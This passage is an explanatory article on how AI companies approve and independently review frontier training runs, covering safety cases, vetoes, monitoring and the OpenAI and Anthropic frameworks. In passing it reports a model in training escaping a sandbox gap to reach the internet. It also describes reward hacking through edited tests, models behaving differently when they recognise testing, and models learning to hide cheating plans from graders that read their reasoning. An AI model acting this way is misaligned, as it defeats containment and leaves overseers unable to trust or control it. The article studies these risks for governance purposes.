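# Internal sign-off and independent review of AI training runs

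## What does it mean to approve a training run?

To train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a company runs a program that adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces, until the model does well at tasks the company has chosen. A training run is one continuous job of this kind, and for the most capable ("frontier") models it often takes weeks on thousands of chips. Someone may have to approve a run before the company starts it, makes it larger or resumes it after an interruption. That person might be the team's own manager, a safety group, a senior executive, a board committee or a reviewer from outside the company.

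Approval before release is a familiar idea, but approval before training is becoming more important as models gain the ability to act. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took a similar view in a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

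### The stages of a run

If a team wants to train a model to write and repair software with little human help, its project passes at least seven points where the company could decide whether to proceed.

| Point | What a yes permits | What approvers can know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The team spends staff time and some computing power on the idea | The plan, and the behaviour of earlier models |
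| Small trial runs | The team trains smaller models, or the full model briefly | Results of similar trials |
| Launch | The full run starts | Trial results, and tests of the containment and monitoring |
| Checkpoint | Training continues past a saved copy of the model | Tests of that copy |
| Restart | A run that stopped after a fault or an alarm continues | The cause of the stop, if anyone has found it |
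| Internal deployment | Staff and company systems use the model for real work | Tests of the trained model, and logs of the run |
| Release | Customers or the public use the model | All of the above, and experience from staff use |

Refusing a training run is cheapest when it is first proposed, but that is also when approvers know the least about it. By the time of release they can test the finished model, but the company has spent the money and any harm from the training itself has already happened.

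Small trials are one way around this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at smaller scale, to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. But a small run may not show what a large one will do. OpenAI acknowledged this limit a month later, when it wrote of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

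A checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, lets approvers examine the model itself instead of a forecast. If training continues during the tests, the results arrive too late to affect the hours or days of training done in the meantime. The tests can also be risky themselves. OpenAI proposed using checkpoints to attack its own containment and find the gaps, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that a safety analysis has to come first.

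Restarts are easy to overlook because the company has already approved the run. Three US agencies, including the standards body NIST, addressed them in voluntary guidance in October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise operators to check before a restart that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, to confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, and to record the remaining risk. They also advise starting or resuming runs only when leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment may cover several runs, which saves work but leaves open how much later runs can differ from the one the assessors had in mind.

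Internal deployment can give a model access to more systems than training does. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on a Chinese technology site, described how OpenAI staff can give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal infrastructure. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and said that it requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Its legal compliance process is narrower. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses catastrophic risks from models it has deployed externally, but from internal use only in some cases.

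### How harm can arise during training

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The model only makes predictions at this stage, so it has little opportunity to affect anything outside the run. It can still be stolen, however, and a thief who copies the parameters has the model even if the company never releases it.

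In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program shifts the parameters towards the behaviour that scored well. The imagined software model attempts a task by running programs, changing files and sending requests to other computers. Developers call a model that acts through tools in this way an agent. They confine it to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If the sandbox has a gap, the agent can reach other people's systems in the first week of a run, long before anybody discusses release. IT之家 reported that a model in training at OpenAI got through such a gap in September 2026 and obtained limited internet access.

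A faulty reward causes a slower kind of harm. Suppose the team rewards the model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model discovers that it can edit the tests. Editing them earns a high score, so training strengthens the habit. This is called reward hacking, which OpenAI defines as finding ways to receive high rewards without achieving the intended outcome. The habit stays in the model's parameters, so every later copy has it too. A review before release could still catch the habit if its tests reveal it, but a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI therefore recommended that developers track this recognition and set levels at which it blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express.

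If a model picks up a bad habit, reviewers can find it at a checkpoint and the team can go back to an earlier copy. The team can't undo an intrusion into someone else's computer, so protection against intrusions has to be in place before the run starts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reflects this by requiring safeguards during development for models at Critical, its highest level of dangerous capability, regardless of deployment plans.

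### Advice, approval, veto and audit

A gate is a point at which work may not continue until a named person or group approves. A meeting about a run that continues in the meantime is not a gate. Neither is a promise to stop if something bad turns up, because the work continues until someone establishes that it has. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies. It found conditions for halting development in eight of them and for halting deployment in nine. These conditions are promises to stop, which a company can make without having any gate before a run.

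The people involved in approving a training run can have quite different powers. An adviser makes recommendations, which the decision-maker may disregard. The work cannot start or continue without an approver's consent, so it waits if the approver says nothing. A veto holder can stop the work alone, but if vetoes are the only control, the work goes ahead unless someone objects. An auditor checks, often afterwards, whether people followed the rules and whether their evidence is sound, and reports to someone else, who may or may not act.

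One organisation can combine all of these in an approval chain, the sequence of people and groups who advise on, approve or can overrule a decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisory group's expertise gives it influence but no power to stop anything. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 reported for a Chinese financial news site that by September 2026 OpenAI was implementing guidelines that give each senior leader who reviews a run a veto.

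Safety engineers have long worried about the difference between advising against a decision and being able to veto it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that four separate groups should all have to sign off before a company continues development past a checkpoint where the risk might be serious. It cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the 1986 launch but could not forbid it. The post concedes that the arrangement works only if the company is committed to it. People are unlikely to use a formal veto if they expect to lose their jobs for doing so.

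Software can enforce part of an approval gate. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI requires researchers to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room then checks that the job is still authorised each time the job requests model output. If Control Room fails, no job receives output. This makes it harder for a hurried team to carry on without permission, but it doesn't improve the judgement of whoever gave that permission.

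### Safety cases and the scope of a yes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI companies became interested in them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments about whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also use deployment as their main example but note that a safety case could inform the decision to begin a training run.

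Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their example, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective, such as that the model lacks certain abilities and that nobody could cause such an event without them. The evidence consists of test results and expert reports. The scope defines where the argument holds and when it expires. In the example, the developer must write a new case once further training exceeds 10% of the computing power used for pretraining. Buhl and colleagues offer this as a sketch and do not claim that such a case would be good enough even for current systems.

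A safety case differs from a checklist in two ways. The developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, whereas a checklist only records whether the tests were done. The system is also presumed unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe, so a gap in the evidence counts against the run. It is uncertain how well safety cases work in practice. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence for this and that critics think they create false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review.

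### What makes a reviewer independent

An independent reviewer did not do the work, does not report to those who did, and gains nothing from its approval. The team's supervisor is not independent, because they usually shaped the project and often stand to share in its success. A colleague from another department may meet the first two requirements but still own company shares that will rise if the model ships on time. An outside firm has no manager inside the company, but it may hope for another contract. Independence is therefore partly a matter of degree, and it helps to ask which of the three requirements a reviewer meets.

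Independence is only one of the things a reviewer needs. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, also lists access, expertise and resources. Even an outsider with no conflicts of interest has little chance of finding what the training team left out if they see only the team's own summary.

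### Four conditions for stopping a problem

Suppose a proposed run has a serious flaw, such as a gap in its sandbox. The approval process stops the run only if four things happen in turn. The flaw must show in the evidence reviewers receive, a reviewer must notice it, and that reviewer must raise it, which can mean contradicting a colleague or delaying an expensive project. Finally, someone with authority must act on the concern.

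Each step has some probability of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, and the probability that the gate stops the flaw is the product of the four. The following numbers are invented. Let the flaw show in the evidence with probability 0.7, and let a reviewer notice a visible flaw with probability 0.6, raise a noticed one with probability 0.8 and get action on a raised one with probability 0.8. Then

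0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.2688, or about 0.27.

The miss rate, the share of real problems that get past the gate, is about 73%, even though no single step looks terrible. Of 100 real problems, 30 never appear in the evidence. Reviewers overlook 28 more, notice about 8 but don't mention them, and raise about 7 that nobody acts on.

The breakdown helps in deciding how to improve the gate. Reviewers who noticed 90% of visible flaws would raise the total from 27% to about 40%. Even if reviewers noticed and reported every visible flaw and managers always followed their advice, the total would reach only 70%, because they would be working from the same evidence. More thorough testing would raise that limit, but it would achieve little where people notice problems and keep quiet.

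Staff can be slow to stop a training run even when the alarm works. In the September incident at OpenAI, a monitor detected the model's behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff didn't manually shut the run down until about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion over whether the run should have stopped.

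### The cost of stopping a safe run

A gate can also fail by stopping a run that would have done no harm. Idle chips, late products and postponed research all cost money, and some of that research may concern safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and wrote that its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. IT之家 reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. These cases indicate how much time and money a mistaken stop would waste, though they don't show that either stop was mistaken.

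False alarms can outnumber correct stops even at a fairly careful gate, because most proposed runs may be safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 runs have a serious flaw. The gate above stops one or two of the five. If it also stops one safe run in ten, it holds up nine or ten of the other 95, and about seven in every eight stops are unnecessary. Staff may then come to see the gate as an obstacle. Outsiders cannot tell how close any company is to this position. For example, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* pointed out that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room to end jobs or how many of those interventions followed false alerts.

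Stopping training runs can be worthwhile even if many of the stops turn out to be unnecessary. Let p be the probability that a run is seriously flawed, H the harm if a flawed run goes ahead, and C the loss from delaying a safe one. If delaying a flawed run does little harm compared with H, stopping is the better choice whenever p × H exceeds (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H). When H is a hundred times C, the threshold is about 1%. A company that expects to bear only a tenth of that harm, and counts only its own losses, would not stop a run unless p exceeded about 9%. Two reviewers can therefore agree on every fact about a run with a 5% chance of a serious flaw and still disagree about whether it should start, if one counts only the company's losses and the other counts everyone's.

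## Who has to say yes inside an AI company?

Evidence alone can't settle whether a training run should start, so someone has to make the final decision. At OpenAI, that is normally the chief executive. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with one other officer. Specialists advise them and the board can intervene, but neither company's main safety framework requires the board to approve a run before it starts.

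A frontier safety framework is a company's own account of how it will manage the most severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what would count as a violation is still unclear.

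### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company's later compliance document still refers to it for the rules on deployment. The framework tracks three areas of ability that could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Review starts when OpenAI plans a new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold in one of these areas, unless an earlier report already covers the risk. The imagined software model would need review if OpenAI planned to sell it. If only staff were going to use it, it would need review if it was an agent and substantially more capable than existing systems.

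The reviewers then receive two documents. A Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests, and a Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. OpenAI does not specify who writes either report, so the people who built the model could write both.

At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. They approve the company's descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen, decide whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. They can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants their recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. They can ask outside experts for an opinion but don't have to.

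The final decision on whether to deploy belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership also accepts whatever risk remains. The framework explicitly rules out a "filibuster" by the advisory group, so leadership can decide without the group's advice.

Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. A member who often advises against launches must therefore rely on the person whose plans they opposed for another term. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions, so a recommendation can depend on one appointee's judgement. Members may meet one of the three requirements for independence, that they did not work on the model themselves, but they don't meet the other two because they work for the company that wants to launch it and the decision-maker appointed them.

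The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. But a decision stands unless directors act, and OpenAI does not require leadership to inform the committee before a decision takes effect. Directors could withdraw a model they thought the company had released too early, but they could not undo a break-in that an agent had committed during training.

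OpenAI is less definite about training than about deployment. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it will choose a checkpoint for review. It does not specify who makes the forecast or how likely the risk must be. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. At the lower High level, the rules depend on the ability. Before large-scale internal use, a model with High cyber ability needs safeguards against causing harm on its own. A model with High self-improvement ability could be helping to build its successor, but it needs only security controls.

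Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's compliance document, the board of OpenAI Ireland also oversees severe risks for the purposes of European Union law. The framework states that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not identify who gives that approval or set a numerical limit for acceptable risk. Its definition of severe harm covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework's definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

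### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It organises review around Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. This includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

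Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Risk Reports are instead scheduled by calendar time, so a training run that takes several weeks could start after one report and finish before the next.

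Anthropic's own specialists draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and deployment. Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints the officer.

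The officer also approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions". This could include the start of a training run, but Anthropic does not define "relevant", so an outsider can't tell which runs need the officer's approval. The same person interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. Some checks limit the officer's power. The board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could notify the officer anonymously of possible violations. They can now also go to an executive who does not report to the officer, and a board member receives complaints about the officer's own conduct.

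The board and the Trust normally see a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. But if a decision relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk because other developers' models already impose so much, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic does not specify who judges whether a decision relies on the argument heavily enough to require this approval. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards on similar grounds if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker protections. It must rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival, but it does not need the board's agreement.

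#### Outside reviewers

Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed externally if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases and has to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic (2026) added both powers to the policy in April. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. These reviewers are the closest to independent of anyone in either company's approval chain.

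The outside reviewers have no veto, and their comments may come too late to influence the decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have usually decided. Anthropic writes that it will try to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

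METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and assessed the risks from Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, almost four months earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators had seen that evidence, but the public could not check their reasoning against it.

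Anthropic can begin using a model internally before it publishes any analysis of the model's risks. It must publish one within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The next Risk Report also covers how the company decided on internal deployments since the previous report. This review happens after the decision, though the officer may have had to approve the deployment at the time.

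### What version 3 changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a general commitment not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this with promises that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own are at least as good.

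The promises don't cover the situation that many people worry about most, a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company pauses alone, it may let the least careful companies set the pace and may lose its ability to do safety research. In the earlier arithmetic, a pause prevents less harm if rivals would cause most of it anyway, so the probability of a serious flaw has to be higher before stopping is worthwhile.

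This argument for a conditional pause is weakest for accidents during a company's own training runs. If an agent escapes from Anthropic's sandbox and breaks into a hospital's computers, a competitor's poor sandbox doesn't reduce the damage. The argument is stronger when a rival's model would give a terrorist the same help with a weapon, because withholding one's own model may then achieve little.

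Opinions on the change differ. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. It also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the old promise was never as firm as it seemed, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described version 3 as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

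Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but this gives an employee who wants a pause no rule to point to. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also called for legislation to limit the pace of development, which would bind his competitors as well.

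#### When is a model "highly capable"?

Both the promises to delay and the compulsory outside review depend on the term "highly capable". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and development. Models reach the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. They also reach it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

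Doubling progress here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold, so that effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled if effective compute grows by a factor of about 81 in a year, rather than 18 (twice 9).

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible, but they reveal a gap in the policy. The policy requires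 outside review when a report covers a highly capable model, but Anthropic's determination was about its research as a whole. The promises to delay can apply to a model the company is about to develop, but only if the conditions about competitors hold.

### How the frameworks score on governance

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Governance includes decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

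Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% meant its framework didn't mention the practice, 50% meant moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% meant an exemplary account. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial governance scores, another gave the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

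| Company | Governance | Reducing risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 49% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 33% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| Best existing score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve on each criterion. Its governance score would be 75%, compared with the median of 20%, a larger gap than in any other area. Companies could therefore make many governance improvements by copying each other, without waiting for new science.

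The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company with good habits and a thin document scores badly. A company can also score well for promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. They also did not judge whether a described process would work well. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had a possible conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

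Anthropic's scores are for the policy that version 3 has since replaced. Version 3 would probably score higher on governance, because it gives the Trust a new role in outside review, and lower on reducing risk, because its promises about pausing are conditional and the method rewards firm commitments.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

These three companies' governance scores are all below the median. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear in most of the twelve frameworks who has the final decision or a veto. They also looked for a dedicated executive risk officer, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft received partial credit for mentioning a related role, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

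The study has more detail on what these companies look for than on who does the checking. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four risk areas that the researchers suggested: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which don't specify who decides. Meta was the most explicit about how harm might happen. In one of its scenarios, a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help.

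xAI shows how a company can remove the trigger for a review. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer had these thresholds. The study does not establish why xAI removed them. Whatever the reason, a reviewer who wanted to object to a similar model could no longer cite the company's own numbers.

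These percentages can't show who prepares the evidence at the three companies, who appoints the reviewers or who can overrule them. The scores are also based on 2025 texts, which the companies may have revised since.

### Do the gates apply to training or to release?

Critics often say that companies' written approval requirements mostly apply to release, after training is over. The table compares the approval chains at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rules are detailed enough to test this criticism.

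| Company | Who prepares and advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Where the written gate applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Authors of the reports not specified; the Safety Advisory Group advises | Chief executive or a designee | The board | **Start:** no general gate in the Preparedness Framework. **Continuation:** safeguards required at Critical; otherwise a checkpoint OpenAI selects. **Internal deployment:** major new agents. **Release:** yes |
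| Anthropic | Internal specialists draft; colleagues and usually outsiders comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No general power specified; the board and the Trust must approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | **Start, continuation and internal deployment:** "relevant" decisions, not defined. **Release:** "relevant" decisions; a published analysis for significantly more capable models |
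| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not identified by the 2025 scores | Not identified by the 2025 scores | Not identified by the 2025 scores | Not identified by the 2025 scores |

The criticism is largely right about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gives four examples of what it covers, all of them deployments or changes to deployments: frontier models for external use, much more capable agents, major changes in how people can use an existing model, and updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI added guidelines, separate from the framework, that require a check before certain reinforcement learning runs.

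The criticism is harder to apply to Anthropic, because the officer's power over "relevant" development decisions could mean that much of training requires the officer's approval, or almost none of it. Anthropic does specify its Risk Report in detail, but that report covers models already in use and appears on a schedule unrelated to any particular training run. According to thezvi, Calvin objects that Anthropic's separate legal compliance document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Under California's law, such frameworks are supposed to address internal deployment, so if Calvin is right, the gap would also matter legally.

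METR's comparison showed that promises to halt development are almost as common across the industry as promises to halt deployment. Far fewer details are public about who must approve a training run before it starts.

#### How much proof is enough?

Even a clear chain of approval leaves the decision-maker wide discretion if the standard of proof is vague. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group must be confident that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic refers to a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, and its Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Neither company gives a probability. A chief executive who accepted a 1% chance of disaster and one who refused a one-in-a-million chance could both claim to have followed the policy. The problem extends beyond these two companies, as Stelling and colleagues gave every company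 they assessed less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

Companies also have to decide what to do when tests are inconclusive. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It concluded that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

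## What must a team show before a frontier training run may start?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for approving frontier RL runs. The team writes a safety case, a colleague argues against it in writing, and several senior leaders review it, any of whom can refuse approval. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines cover only RL, not internal or external deployment. They don't cover pretraining either. OpenAI calls for documentation before "continuing" a run, while 卜 reported that the rule also applies to starting one.

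### The safety case

The safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, the team has to show that the run won't reward bad behaviour. OpenAI suggests that AI agents find and repair flaws in the training tasks that a model could exploit, and that people also check the tasks. The team also adjusts the graders so that cheating lowers the score. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced the guidelines' headings, which also include a study of earlier runs and worst-case stress tests.

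Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. If a grader penalized a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model could learn to cheat without writing down its plan. The monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

To contain the model, the team must secure both the sandbox and the computers that host it. It must also run test attacks on every service the model could reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages, because a secure sandbox is little use if a shared service has a vulnerability. The team must keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, so that neither a model nor a careless employee can erase what an investigator may need.

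Monitoring must catch most real misbehaviour (high recall), which usually means more false alarms. Priority alerts go to a person on call, who must respond within a fixed time.

### The critique, the vetoes and the pause

Once the safety case is ready, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes their own assessment of the risk. The training team must reply to it. Chinese press accounts call this assessment a dissent report, but Mowshowitz gives OpenAI's English heading as "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why, so the critic starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes.

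Senior leaders then review the case. They include the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. By contrast, the Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a deployment on its own.

The leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case and incident response. OpenAI wants their performance reviews to reflect this, so that training teams have their own reason to put safety first.

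If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if somebody discovers a problem, such as a new security hole, that undermines the safety case. IT之家 reported that the team should also be able to trace everywhere it has used a misaligned model, for example to grade another model's work or to generate training data. Otherwise, misaligned behavior could spread to models outside the original run.

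The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. After a serious incident, researchers investigate the cause by rerunning parts of the training with something changed. Employees can request the original records, and OpenAI publishes the conclusions when the investigation ends.

### What was in force, and when

Part of the monitoring was in place before the guidelines existed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aimed in August to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. The company expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. This applied to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

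In late September, OpenAI was reportedly still introducing the critique, the individual vetoes, the performance reviews and the automatic pause, and it expected to revise them over the following weeks. OpenAI wrote only that safety documentation "should be required", and it had not finished the framework that would turn the guidelines into rules. It aspired to safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, a goal it called its "north star".

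Frontier training restarted on 1 October after the September pause, and OpenAI then announced stricter containment. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that models now use an "offline world" of stored web pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI will keep this restriction until its other safeguards improve enough to justify more access, but it did not say what improvement would be enough.

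By 18 November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. Control Room helps enforce them by withholding model output from any job without an approved safety case. OpenAI's decisions about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests that this review is optional. None of this shows whether a critic has ever changed a run or a leader has ever vetoed one.

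### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable procedure for training runs. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic sketched what safety cases for more dangerous models might look like. They wrote that a safety case should ideally conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system. The sketches show how to build such an argument, and the researchers did not present them as complete safety cases.

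Anthropic's current policy may let several parties block a big advance in capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counted the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as veto points, and described the policy as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident.

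Google DeepMind's review process begins with test results. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on LessWrong, quotes the company's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Since a model must exist before it can be tested, this review can affect how training continues but not whether it starts.

### An invented run

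The imagined software model can again illustrate how OpenAI's procedure might work. Its team proposes a six-week RL run with 500,000 programming tasks. The model can run commands, edit files and download software from a package cache, a stored copy of public software used in place of internet access. The numbers are invented.

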